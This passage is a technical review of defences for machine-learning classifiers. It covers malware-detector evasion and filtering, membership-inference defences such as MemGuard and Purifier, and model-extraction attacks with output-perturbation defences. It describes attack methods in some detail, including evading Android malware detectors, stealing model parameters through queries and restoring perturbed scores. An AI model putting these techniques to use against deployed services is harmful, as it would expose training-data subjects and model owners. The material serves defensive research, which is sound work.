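An attack on the feature list is practical only if someone can build a working app with that list. According to *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), the attacker needs a way to make the change, the app must keep its behaviour and look plausible, and the change must survive any preprocessing before detection. Features also come in groups, so an attacker who copies a map routine from a harmless app gets the routine's permissions and function calls too, whether or not they help the disguise.

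These requirements make attacks harder. *DroidBreaker* (2026) found that earlier studies had overestimated the attacks' success because many edited apps failed to build or stopped working properly. But it also demonstrated edits that work at scale, so the requirements give limited protection.

Besides adding features, an attacker can edit an app's code to hide existing ones. Zhou and colleagues' eight code-disguising attacks encrypted text, renamed components or called system functions indirectly so that Drebin would miss them. The detector alone caught at most 0.3% of the disguised Drebin malware, while MalPurifier caught all of it. However, only malware was disguised in this test. Legitimate developers also obscure their code to protect it from copying, and the test did not measure how often the filter would flag their apps.

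In another set of experiments, Zhou and colleagues described each app by how its functions call one another. They retrained the filter on these descriptions, including 500 disguised examples, and counted an attack as failed if the edited app crashed. Across five attacks, MalPurifier's accuracy ranged from 79% to 94%, compared with 47% to 75% for PAD-SMA. Four of the attacks could query the system only ten times. Random edits were the most effective attack against MalPurifier on both collections, ahead even of an attack that used full knowledge of the detector, so the more sophisticated attacks were probably weaker than they could have been.

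Herzog and colleagues tested less restricted attackers, who could each add up to 100 pieces of code from a pool of 33,280 taken from harmless apps. The researchers calculated how these additions would change the app's feature list. An attacker with full knowledge evaded nearly all the existing detectors at least 95% of the time. The exceptions were detectors designed so that additions could never help the attacker, and RAMDA, which contains a variational auto-encoder and which the attacker evaded 64% of the time. RAMDA's auto-encoder is part of the detector, so this is only indirect evidence that a separate filter would help.

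Their own detector, MalSets, makes additions useless to the attacker. It converts each feature s into several numbers φⱼ(s), takes the largest value of each over all the app's features, and computes

score = b + Σⱼ wⱼ · maxₛ φⱼ(s), with every wⱼ ≥ 0.

Adding a feature cannot lower a maximum, so the score cannot fall. None of the five attacks evaded MalSets. The restriction lowered its F1 score from 48.1% to 38.4%. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. An operator also has to replace the existing detector, and the guarantee does not cover attacks that remove features. Putting an auto-encoder before MalSets could break the guarantee, because the auto-encoder might delete the suspicious features.

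Some malware prevents analysis tools from correctly extracting the features that a filter needs as input. Infosecurity Magazine's *APK Malformation Found in Thousands of Android Malware Samples* reports on more than 3,000 malicious apps with deliberately malformed files. The apps install and run normally but make analysis tools crash or misread them.

### When new apps no longer resemble the training data

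Harmless apps and malware both change over time, which researchers call concept drift. Developers add new functions, and malware authors imitate harmless software. *REPLICANT* (2026) points out that drift and evasion partly overlap, because malware authors change their programs to avoid detection.

Malware detectors can become much less accurate on newer apps. In *Moirae* (2026), a detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 was 92% accurate on apps from 2017 but 62% on apps from 2021. Zhou and colleagues divided their collections at random, so apps from the same period appeared in both training and testing. *McNdroid* (2026), which introduces a collection of 858,859 dated samples, warns that hidden biases of this kind can make results look too good.

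The detector used with MalPurifier might do much worse on newer apps. Herzog and colleagues trained a detector of almost the same design on apps from 2021, updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested it on apps from mid-2022 to the end of 2024. Its F1 score was 37.5%. Zhou and colleagues' unfiltered detector had scored 93.6% on Drebin and 99.2% on AndroZoo. The labelling rules also differed, so drift explains only part of the difference.

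A filter has the same problem. In Herzog and colleagues' data, 85% of the distinct features in the test period had never appeared in the training year. A filter with a fixed list of 10,000 features ignores new ones, and it may change a new kind of harmless app to fit an old pattern. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that MalPurifier may become less effective as malware evolves. Their filter also improved four other kinds of detector without retraining, so replacing the detector may not require a new filter. But that test used the same collections of apps, so it does not measure how well the filter works as apps change.

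### Network traffic

Network intrusion detectors look for attacks in features such as packet rates and the time between packets. *Enhancing Robustness Against Adversarial Examples in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2020) used denoising auto-encoders to make such a detector harder to fool. *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification for Intrusion Detection* (Merzouk, Beurier and colleagues, 2025) tested diffusion filters on two datasets against five attacks. Some settings removed much of the attacks' effect with little loss of performance on ordinary traffic.

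The Chinese-language article *网络流量对抗样本行为意图建模防御方法研究* notes that input filters tend to alter important traffic features, such as packet rates, which makes the detector less accurate on normal traffic. Its method combines diffusion with an auto-encoder that receives a description of what the traffic appears to be doing. According to the English abstract, this raised accuracy by more than 13% without harming the detector's original performance.

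It is less clear whether the attacks in such tests could happen on a real network. *GADoT* (2022) criticises earlier defences, including denoising auto-encoders, for using altered feature values without explaining how to turn them into real traffic. Merzouk (2024) argues that adversarial examples are a concrete threat only if an attacker can carry them out on real networks.

*Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) found that saving altered traffic as ordinary network files and reading it back weakened or removed the attackers' changes. Experiments that feed altered numbers directly to a detector may therefore overstate a filter's value, because the changes it removes might not have survived in real traffic. *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), a survey published in July, still describes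 purification for intrusion detection as a "potential direction".

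## Purifier: reshaping confidence scores to protect training data

Purifier sits after the classifier, unlike the filters described so far, and reshapes the confidence scores so that they reveal less about whose records were in the training data. Ziqi Yang of Zhejiang University and several groups of co-authors published versions of it in 2020, 2023 and 2025. The first version aimed to keep the predicted class unchanged. The later two deliberately return the wrong class for some training records, because the predicted class can also reveal whether a record was in the training data.

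### Why confidence scores reveal membership

Training pushes a classifier to give the correct class a probability close to 1 for every training record. A large network can partly achieve this by memorising individual records, which does not help with new ones. Suppose a hospital's classifier chooses among three diagnoses and returns these scores for two patients:

- (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) for a patient whose record was in the training data
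- (0.62, 0.30, 0.08) for a new patient

Both patients get the same diagnosis, but an attacker who sees the scores would guess that the first one was a member. The other entries help as well as the top score. One measure that uses the whole list is the normalised entropy,

−(1/log k) Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ,

which is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when all k classes are equally likely. It is 0.10 for the first patient and 0.78 for the second.

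The difference is rarely this clear, because classifiers also give many new records high confidence scores. Attackers therefore often train a "shadow" model on their own data, so they know which records it was trained on. They use its scores to train a second classifier to distinguish members from non-members, then apply that classifier to the real model's scores. Researchers usually test such attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing is right 50% of the time.

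The predicted class also gives something away. In the simplest attack, the attacker knows a record's true class and guesses "member" whenever the model gets it right. The accuracy of this "gap attack" is

½ + (a_train − a_test)/2,

where a_train and a_test are the model's accuracy on training records and on new ones. One classifier used to test Purifier recognises 530 people from photographs in a collection called FaceScrub530. It is right on 100% of its training photographs and 77.7% of new ones, so the gap attack is right about 61% of the time.

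### MemGuard: adversarial examples as a defence

The attacker's second classifier can be fooled like any other. Jia, Salem and colleagues (2019), in *MemGuard*, therefore turned the confidence scores themselves into adversarial examples. The operator trains a membership classifier g, which estimates the probability that a list of scores s came from a member. For each query, MemGuard looks for the smallest change r that gives

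g(s + r) = 0.5

without altering the predicted class. The result must still be a valid list of probabilities. MemGuard then adds r with probability min(ε/‖r‖₁, 1), where ε is the average distortion the operator will accept. Changing (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) to (0.80, 0.12, 0.08), for example, moves the entries by 0.36 in total. With ε = 0.18, MemGuard would make this change half the time. It has to make the same choice whenever the same record comes back, or an attacker could recover the true scores by asking repeatedly.

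The operator doesn't know the attacker's classifier, so MemGuard relies on transfer from g. It also solves a new optimisation problem for every query, which makes it very slow.

### The 2020 version of Purifier

Yang, Shao and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Model Inversion and Membership Inference Attacks via Prediction Purification*, replaced this search with one pass through an auto-encoder B. They trained B on the classifier's scores for a reference set of records that it had never seen. The loss is

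L(B) = average of ‖B(f(x)) − f(x)‖₂ + λ · H(B(f(x)), c(x)),

where c(x) is the class that f predicts. The first term keeps the new scores close to the old ones. The second is a cross-entropy that penalises B for giving that class a low probability. Because B has only learned patterns found in non-members' scores, it should rebuild a member's scores to look like a non-member's.

As with MagNet, the loss does not guarantee this, because B could bring the first term to zero by copying the scores exactly, which would leave the difference between members and non-members intact. Purifier protects members only if B is somewhat inaccurate and pulls different lists of scores towards a few common patterns. On Purchase100, a set of shopping records in 100 classes, enlarging the reference set from 40,000 to 60,000 records made the rebuilt scores more accurate but raised the success of an adaptive attack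 from 52.8% to 54.2%.

Yang and colleagues could also train B against two opponents. One is a network R that tries to reconstruct the input x from the filtered scores, as in model inversion. B then minimises

L(B) − α‖x − R(B(f(x)))‖₂,

so it gains by making R's reconstruction worse. The other opponent tries to tell rebuilt scores from original ones, and B learns to fool it. The operator discards both opponents after training.

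Yang and colleagues report that Purifier reduced membership inference accuracy by "up to 15%", meaning percentage points. The largest drop, on FaceScrub530, was from 75.0% to 60.4%, or about 20% in relative terms. On Purchase100, the strongest attack was right 70.4% of the time without a filter, 67.4% with the plain auto-encoder and 58.1% with both opponents added, so most of the protection there came from the opponents. The gap attack, which uses the predicted class but not the confidence scores, was right 58.0% of the time on the same classifier. Purifier had therefore removed nearly all the advantage that the strongest attack gained from the scores.

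Model inversion became much less accurate on faces, where the mean squared error of the reconstructions rose almost fourfold, from 0.0114 to 0.0448. This probably overstates the benefit a little, because an attacker could ignore everything but the predicted class, which the 2020 filter almost always keeps. In a later comparison by Yang's group, an attacker who received only that class had an error of 0.0420, which would make the true increase at most about 3.7-fold. On the other two datasets the error rose by only 4% and 7%, but inversion had not worked well there to begin with.

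Purifier lowered classification accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points and changed the scores by less than 5.5%, measured as the Euclidean distance between the original and filtered scores. On average, it made predictions take 1.64 times as long, compared with about 7,600 times for MemGuard. MemGuard defended slightly better against membership inference on Purchase100 when the operator allowed only very small distortions.

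An operator also has to set aside suitable reference data, such as the 10,000 photographs used for the face classifier. When Yang and colleagues trained that classifier's filter on CIFAR-10 pictures instead, accuracy on new faces fell from 77.7% to 50.3%.

### Attacks that need only the predicted class

If a filter never changes the predicted class, then

top class of B(f(x)) = top class of f(x), for every x.

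An attacker who looks only at the class therefore receives the same answers with or without the filter, so every label-only attack works equally well however much the filter changes the scores. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) made this argument against a family of defences they call "confidence masking", naming MemGuard and the 2020 Purifier as examples.

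The argument would matter little if the predicted class revealed almost nothing, so Choquette-Choo and colleagues built stronger attacks than the gap attack. These rely on a record's distance to the class boundary in place of its score. For a simple two-class model with score h(x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), the distance to the boundary is

σ⁻¹(h(x)) / ‖w‖.

An attacker who knows the distance from the boundary learns nothing more from the score. Deep networks don't follow this formula exactly, but members still tend to lie farther from the boundary.

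One attack finds a misclassified point and moves along the decision boundary towards the record, using only predicted classes. A second, which takes less work, adds random noise to the record many times and counts how often the prediction stays the same. A third shifts or rotates a picture slightly, which works especially well if the model was trained on shifted or rotated copies. The table shows how often the attacks were right. The label-only column gives results for the boundary attack on MNIST and the noise attack on the other two datasets. The Location dataset contains users' check-ins on the social network Foursquare.

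| Data | Gap attack | Scores, no filter | Scores, MemGuard | Label-only, with or without MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 53.2% | 55.7% | 50.0% | 57.8% |
| Purchase100 | 67.1% | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Location | 72.1% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |

MemGuard's apparently perfect result in the fourth column comes from an attack trained on scores without MemGuard. Anyone who receives a list of scores can read off the top class and run the gap attack, so a competent score-based attack should never do worse than that. Choquette-Choo and colleagues recommend the gap attack as a routine check for this reason. If a score-based attack does much worse than the gap attack, the filter has disrupted that particular attack, which is little evidence that it protects privacy.

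The leaks in these tests are larger than many operators would see, because the models were trained on only 1,000 to 10,000 records and overfitted heavily. The noise attack in the table also used 10,000 queries per record. On CIFAR-10, however, fewer than 100 queries were enough to beat the gap attack by four percentage points, and the boundary attack matched the best score-based attack with about 2,500 queries. Choquette-Choo and colleagues estimate the cost at about $0.25 per record.

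They did not run these attacks on Purifier, but Yang and colleagues had tested it against the gap attack, whose accuracy on faces was 61.36% without the filter and 61.34% with it. The filter occasionally changes a prediction, so the argument doesn't apply to it exactly, but these changes were too rare to help.

Researchers have since extended label-only attacks to language models. According to *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026), *PETAL* infers membership from generated text by using similarity in meaning as a substitute for the probabilities of words or word fragments.

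### Adding noise and changing labels

*Purifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022; conference version 2023) is designed to hide three differences between members and non-members. Members get more confident scores. The scores of members in the same class are also more alike, which some attacks exploit by comparing groups of records. Finally, the model is more accurate on members, which the gap attack uses.

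To hide the differences in the scores, they replaced the auto-encoder with a conditional variational one. Its encoder turns a list of scores into a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ² for each number in the code, and the decoder receives a random draw from that range. Both halves also receive the predicted class, which is the "conditional" part. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Data Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models by Mitigating Prediction Distinguishability*, the journal version of 2025, give the loss as the average reconstruction error plus

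−½ Σᵢ (1 + log σᵢ² − μᵢ² − σᵢ²).

This extra term is lowest when every mean is 0 and every variance is 1, which makes the code pure noise. Training therefore balances keeping the scores accurate against adding noise to break up the members' tight clusters.

The noise did almost nothing against a label-only attack on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The attack's AUC (0.5 is chance) fell by only 0.0016. Adding a "label swapper" lowered it by another 0.0644. The swapper changes the predicted class for a share

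(a_train − a_test) / a_train

of the training records, which brings accuracy on members down to the level of accuracy on new records. For the face classifier this share is 22.3%, or about 6,700 of its 30,000 training photographs.

Purifier picks the records to swap once, in advance, and stores the classifier's scores for them. If it chose afresh for each query, an attacker could submit the same record repeatedly and see the answer change, which would happen only for members. When a query produces scores very close to a stored list, Purifier treats the input as a member and swaps its class. The 2023 version switches to the second most likely class. The 2025 version picks another class at random and makes the swap before the auto-encoder rebuilds the scores, which helps to disguise the swap.

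The table gives results for the 2023 version. In the "score attack", the attacker uses the scores and the true class, and already knows half the members of the training set. "Class only" means that the operator withholds the scores altogether.

| Data and filter | Accuracy on members | Accuracy on new records | Score attack | Gap attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100, none | 100.0% | 84.4% | 70.4% | 57.8% |
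| Purchase100, MemGuard | 100.0% | 84.4% | 62.3% | 57.8% |
| Purchase100, class only | 100.0% | 84.4% | 57.7% | 57.8% |
| Purchase100, Purifier | 86.6% | 83.2% | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| FaceScrub530, none | 100.0% | 77.7% | 69.3% | 61.2% |
| FaceScrub530, MemGuard | 100.0% | 77.7% | 62.5% | 61.2% |
| FaceScrub530, class only | 100.0% | 77.7% | 57.9% | 61.2% |
| FaceScrub530, Purifier | 77.6% | 77.5% | 51.6% | 50.0% |

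In the 2025 tests, Purifier reduced the success of nine membership attacks on the face classifier to near chance and lowered the classifier's accuracy on new photographs by 0.6 percentage points. The accuracy loss was under 0.7 points on most datasets and 2.02 points on CIFAR-100. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to the lookup, which sometimes misidentifies a new record as a member and swaps its class. The inversion error on faces rose to 0.0454, about the same as in 2020.

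The boundary attack remains a concern. It had an AUC of 0.62 on faces against the 2023 version, down from 0.77 without a filter. The reported protection was better in the 2025 tests, but the attack was limited to 300 evaluations per record, compared with 15,000 in 2023. Choquette-Choo and colleagues needed about 2,500 queries for a similar attack to perform at its best, so the later result may be due more to the limit on evaluations than to improvements in the filter.

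Purifier also became much slower, because it now compares each query with stored records. On Purchase100, the 2025 version took 67 times as long as the unfiltered classifier. MemGuard took 186 times as long as Purifier, compared with 4,636 times as long in 2020.

### What the wrong answers cost

The reported loss of accuracy covers only records outside the training set. For the photographs in the face classifier's training set, accuracy fell from 100% to 77.6%. Even if people in the training set now get the same service as everyone else, their errors are harder to justify than the classifier's own errors on new records, because Purifier introduces them by replacing correct answers. Checking the same record again gives the same wrong answer.

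This matters more when training records often come back as queries. A shop that classifies new customers may hardly notice, but a hospital that runs a patient's old scan through the system again could receive a false diagnosis. Jia and colleagues designed MemGuard never to change the predicted class because even a 1% loss of accuracy may be intolerable in finance or healthcare.

The swaps may also create a new way to identify members. An attacker could submit a training picture and a copy with an invisible change. If the lookup matches the original but not the copy, the original gets a false class and the copy gets the true one. An ordinary classifier rarely changes its answer after such a small change, so the disagreement is strong evidence that the picture was in the training data.

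Yang and colleagues anticipated this, so the lookup also accepts scores that are close to a stored list. This tolerance works only for very small changes to the picture. On CIFAR-10, when members were changed by half a brightness level, about the smallest change that can survive when a picture is stored, the 2025 version recognised 69% of those altered at random and 62% of those altered by an attack. On faces, the 2023 version was reliable only for changes below 10⁻¹⁰, millions of times smaller than one brightness level. These figures measure the lookup alone, and Yang and colleagues do not report how well an attack based on comparing answers would do. Such an attack could expose only members whose class had been swapped, but it might identify those with great confidence.

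A similar problem affects other filters that consult the training data. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) shows that a filter meant to stop a system from repeating its training data verbatim can enable near-perfect membership inference, because the filter's behaviour depends on that data. Once trained, the 2020 Purifier used only the classifier's scores, so the data-processing inequality ensured that it revealed nothing the scores had not. That guarantee does not extend to the label swapper, because it also consults the training data.

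### What an average hides

An attack accuracy of 51.6% can hide the complete exposure of some records because it is an average over all of them. Suppose an attacker can identify a share m of the members with certainty and labels everyone else a non-member. On equal numbers of members and non-members, the attacker is right (1 + m)/2 of the time. An accuracy of 51.6% could therefore mean that about 3% of the members are completely exposed, which is more than 900 of the 30,000 photographs in the face classifier's training set, or that a faint leak is spread over all 30,000.

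Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, use an absurd defence called "name and shame" to show that a defence can have a good average privacy score even when one person has no privacy. The defence publishes whether that person was in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else, so adding more people to the test makes its average score as good as we like.

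They found a milder version of this in ordinary classifiers. Their attack, LiRA, trains many shadow models with and without a given record, then checks which group's scores the real model's score more closely resembles. On CIFAR-10, with a threshold that wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of non-members, LiRA identified 4% of all members. Aerni and colleagues then used 20,000 models to measure the risk to each picture separately. When the most exposed picture was a member, LiRA identified it 99.9% of the time at the same false-positive rate. The most exposed pictures were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a boat on land. In a medical dataset, the equivalent might be a patient with a rare condition.

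Training 20,000 models for every test is impractical, so Aerni and colleagues suggest planting 500 "canaries", records chosen to be as exposed as the most vulnerable real ones. For an ordinary classifier, pictures with random wrong labels work well, and 64 models are enough. The researchers tested five defences this way, with attacks adapted to each, and found about ten times as much leakage as standard tests had indicated. One of the five, HAMP, randomises the confidence scores but keeps the classes in the same order, so it too leaves the predicted class unchanged.

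They did not test Purifier. Its 2025 evaluation included a version of LiRA but measured the attack by average accuracy, so we don't know how well Purifier protects the most exposed members. The auto-encoder may protect them poorly, because it learned from typical non-members and an unusual record may produce scores unlike any in the reference set.

### Differential privacy as the alternative

Differential privacy limits the risk to every record, including the most unusual. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

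P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Adding or removing one person can therefore change the probability of any result only slightly when ε and δ are small. An attack with a false-positive rate φ can identify a member with probability at most e^ε · φ + δ. With ε = 1, a negligible δ and φ = 0.1%, this limit is 0.27%. It holds for any attack, including label-only attacks and those that use all the model's parameters. With ε = 8, e^ε is almost 3,000, and the guarantee rules out almost nothing at that false-positive rate.

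The usual method, DP-SGD, limits the length of each record's gradient at each training step and adds random noise, so that no single record can move the parameters far. The noise also makes the model less accurate. According to Aerni and colleagues, accuracy above 91% on CIFAR-10 currently requires settings for which ε exceeds 10⁸, which makes the privacy guarantee meaningless.

Even so, DP-SGD tuned for high accuracy leaked less in their tests than any of the five other defences, all of which were at least 88% accurate. Its formal guarantee was worthless at those settings, but limiting each record's influence and masking it with noise still helped in practice. The tests covered only CIFAR-10. Choquette-Choo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their label-only attacks. They got the best balance of privacy and accuracy by starting with a model trained on other, non-private data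 and then applying differential privacy.

A filter like Purifier is most attractive when an operator cannot retrain the model and so cannot use DP-SGD. Operators can also combine the two. If a model is already differentially private, a filter that uses only its scores cannot weaken the guarantee, but a label swapper could, because it looks up the training records again for every query.

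## Filtering outputs to make a model harder to copy

Confidence scores reveal information about both the training data and how the model works. An attacker who collects enough of them can build a copy of the model, then use it without paying or study it in private to prepare an evasion attack. Purifier is meant to prevent inference about the training data, not copying. Other researchers have built output filters to prevent copying, and the attacks on those filters suggest how well an auto-encoder would work in the same role.

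### Copying a model with ten inputs

Suppose a lender's model takes ten numbers about an applicant and estimates the probability p that the applicant will repay a loan. The model is a logistic regression, which computes

p = σ(w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀x₁₀ + b), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

It has eleven unknowns, the ten weights and b. An attacker who receives exact scores can undo σ, because

log(p/(1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀x₁₀ + b.

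Each score therefore gives one linear equation. The attacker first submits ten zeros. If the score is 0.60, then b = log(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41. If setting x₁ to 1 and leaving the rest at zero gives a score of 0.80, then w₁ + b is about 1.39 and w₁ is about 0.98. Nine more queries reveal the other weights. Any eleven inputs work if their equations are independent.

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied logistic regressions this way on several datasets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested. The number of queries depends on the number of unknowns, not on the amount of training data. They also trained a digit classifier on Amazon's prediction service and copied it through the public interface, which took 650 queries, 70 seconds and about seven cents.

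If the lender returns only "approve" or "reject", and approves whenever p is above 0.5, the attacker can still find points on the boundary between the two decisions. To find each point, the attacker starts with an approved applicant and a rejected one and repeatedly halves the distance between them. Ten queries locate the point to within about a thousandth of the original distance. The boundary is the flat surface where w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀x₁₀ + b = 0, and ten points in general position determine it, so about a hundred queries are enough to approximate it.

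The attacker cannot learn the scale of the scores from these queries. A copy whose eleven numbers are all five times too large makes the same decisions as the original, but it gives a score of 0.88 where the original gives 0.60. One exact score away from the boundary would be enough to determine the scale.

In practice, Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average for an attack of this type, fifty times as many as with exact scores. A less exact method needed fewer queries. It trains a copy on the answers to random queries, then queries the inputs about which the copy is least certain and retrains it. With 827 queries on average, the copies agreed with the originals on more than 99% of inputs.

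### What rounding changes

If the lender rounds scores to two decimal places, the equations are no longer exact. Near p = 0.5 this matters little, because an error of 0.005 in the score changes log(p/(1 − p)) by only 0.02. But if the reported score is 0.99, the true score could be anywhere from 0.985 to 0.995, and log(p/(1 − p)) anywhere from 4.2 to 5.3. The attacker can choose inputs with scores near 0.5, or send extra queries so that the errors average out.

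The attacker can also use repeated halving to find a point at which the reported score changes from 0.59 to 0.60. The true score there is 0.595, which gives an almost exact equation. With eleven such points, at about ten queries each, the attacker can find all the unknowns, including the scale, as long as the points do not all lie at the same step. Labels alone have only one step, at 0.5, which is why the scale stays hidden. For this model, rounding raises the number of queries needed from 11 to about 110.

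Tramèr and colleagues measured how rounding the outputs of logistic regressions with several classes affected an attack that copies them. Rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one that used only labels.

Rounding did more to protect some decision trees. A decision tree sorts each input through a series of questions until it reaches an end point, or leaf. The attack on trees changes one input value at a time and checks whether the leaf changes, using the score only to identify the leaf. Rounding scores to three or four decimals severely weakened this attack on several trees, because different leaves then had the same score.

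### Training a copy of a neural network

The equations for a neural network are not linear, so the attacker uses gradient descent to search for parameters that fit the model's answers. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, 1,112 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 98.2% of test inputs, and 11,125 queries raised this to 99.96%. When the model returned only labels, copying similar networks with 99.2% agreement took 108,200 queries on average.

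A copy can also reduce the number of queries that other attacks need. Tramèr and colleagues copied a face recogniser for 40 people with 41,216 queries, then ran model inversion on the copy, which needs no further access to the service. They recovered all 40 faces and estimate that attacking the service directly would have taken around 800,000 queries.

Attackers of larger networks usually aim to copy the behaviour and leave the exact parameters alone. In an attack called KnockoffNets, the attacker sends the service ordinary pictures from a public collection and trains a new network g on the answers. If y is the list of scores for a picture x, training minimises the average of

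−Σᵢ yᵢ log gᵢ(x).

*ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) ran this attack with 50,000 pictures, assuming that the attacker knew the original network's design. On Caltech256, which contains photographs of everyday objects, the original was 85.7% accurate and the copy 83.0%. On CUB200, which contains photographs of 200 bird species, the figures were 82.2% and 71.3%. On CIFAR-10 they were 93.7% and 87.3%.

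When the service returned only the predicted class, the copies' accuracy fell to 72.5%, 49.1% and 83.5%. An attacker who could make more queries recovered part of the loss by submitting several shifted or rotated versions of each picture and averaging the answers, which raised accuracy to 75.8%, 53.3% and 86.2%. Withholding the scores therefore hindered copying considerably for the bird classifier and hardly at all for CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes.

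### Recovering a network's parameters from labels

Cryptographers have treated a network's parameters like a secret key. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) showed how to recover the parameters from predicted classes alone.

The attack applies to networks built from ReLUs. Such a network is linear wherever no neuron switches on or off, so the boundary between two classes consists of flat pieces. The boundary usually bends where a neuron switches. The attack finds a point on the boundary by binary search, follows the flat piece until it bends, and records the directions of the two pieces that meet there. Enough bends caused by the same neuron determine its weights, up to an unknown scaling factor.

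The attacker must then find out on which side of the bend the neuron is active. The neuron usually has more influence on later layers when it is active, so the next bend caused by a later layer tends to be closer on that side. Because this doesn't always hold, the attacker takes a vote over hundreds of bends. After recovering a whole layer, the attacker moves on to the next.

The test network had 832 neurons in four hidden layers and 935,370 parameters, and it classified CIFAR-10 pictures with 52% accuracy. Recovering the weights took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine, and finding the active sides took about 8.5 more. But this was a proof of concept. Carlini and colleagues assumed perfect knowledge of the earlier layers, calculated the directions of the flat pieces from the model itself, and left out the time needed to sort the bends by neuron, which would have been weeks.

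Doing all of this through queries would take a very large number of them. The early layers needed a few thousand bends, but later ones could need millions. A picture has 3,072 colour values, so measuring the direction of one flat piece in the obvious way takes roughly 3,000 boundary points. At 20 queries per point and two pieces per bend, a million bends would take about 120 billion queries.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, were the first to carry out the whole attack by queries on deep networks trained on real data. Their networks were much smaller, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. They worked out the active sides from the bends already collected, without more queries. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random noise inputs, but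 the agreement on real pictures could be different.

*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports a faster way to sort the bends, which speeds up the attack by several orders of magnitude, and extends the attack to LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), however, shows that a single neuron that is almost always active can block the attack. The attacker must see the neuron switch off to recover its weights, which becomes exponentially harder in deeper networks.

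The attacks also require the attacker to know the network's design and be able to submit any numbers at high precision. A service that accepts ordinary image files, with 256 brightness levels per colour, does not allow such precise inputs. For now, parameter recovery from labels is a realistic threat mainly to small models that accept raw numbers. An output filter that preserves the predicted class does not prevent this recovery, just as it does not prevent label-only membership inference.

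### Altering the scores on purpose

Training a copy is the more practical attack, and most output filters aim to disrupt it. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2020), in *Prediction Poisoning*, proposed returning scores that send the copy's training in the wrong direction. Let G(y) be the gradient the attacker's network would compute from the true scores y. The filter looks for altered scores ỹ that maximise

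the angle between G(ỹ) and G(y), with ‖ỹ − y‖₁ ≤ ε.

The total change to the scores is at most ε. The operator cannot see the attacker's network, so the filter has to compute both gradients on a stand-in network. Orekondy and colleagues reported that their defence increased the attacker's error rate by a factor of up to 85 with little effect on honest users. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) introduced a successor that disturbs the gradient more.

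Tang and colleagues designed two filters. ModelGuard-W changes the scores in the way that most harms an attacker who uses them as given. ModelGuard-S is designed for an attacker who tries to recover the true scores, and makes this harder by returning the same output for many different inputs.

ModelGuard-S keeps an ordered list of reference answers for each class. For a new query, it returns the first reference answer within a distance ε of the true scores. If there is none, it returns the true scores and adds them to the list. Suppose ε is 0.5 and the first query has scores of (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), which become a reference. A later query with scores of (0.65, 0.25, 0.10) is 0.30 away, so the user receives (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) again. A query with scores of (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) is 0.70 away and becomes a new reference. An attacker who receives (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) cannot tell which of many possible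 sets of scores the model produced.

### D-DAE and other attacks that restore the scores

*D-DAE* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attack that recognises which defence a service uses and undoes it. The attacker trains small shadow models and applies known defences to their scores, which gives pairs of true and altered scores. One network learns to recognise the defence from a set of answers. Another, the restorer, learns to turn altered scores back into true ones. The attacker then queries the real service, runs every answer through the restorer and trains the copy on the results.

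*Augmenting Model Extraction Attacks Against Disruption-Based Defenses* (2024) describes an attack with the same two parts. The attack improved the accuracy of copies by up to 82.42% against four defences, and gave promising results against unknown defences on commercial services from Microsoft Azure and Face++.

Tang and colleagues added an attack that uses a lookup table. The attacker runs many possible lists of scores through the filter and averages the ones that give the answer the service returned. The table below shows the accuracy of the copies in their tests. In the "as received" columns, the attacker trained on the altered scores directly. The "best attack" columns give the highest accuracy from any attack they tried.

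| Defence | Caltech256, as received | Caltech256, D-DAE | Caltech256, best attack | CUB200, as received | CUB200, D-DAE | CUB200, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 71.3% | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Prediction poisoning | 66.2% | 80.2% | 82.8% | 49.9% | 60.9% | 71.2% |
| Rounding to one decimal | 79.5% | 75.2% | 81.8% | 63.3% | 46.1% | 66.3% |
| Predicted class only | 72.5% | 73.2% | 75.8% | 49.1% | 48.9% | 53.3% |
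| ModelGuard-W | 56.0% | 51.0% | 80.8% | 32.1% | 23.1% | 67.7% |
| ModelGuard-S | 71.7% | 74.3% | 75.2% | 53.0% | 45.5% | 55.6% |

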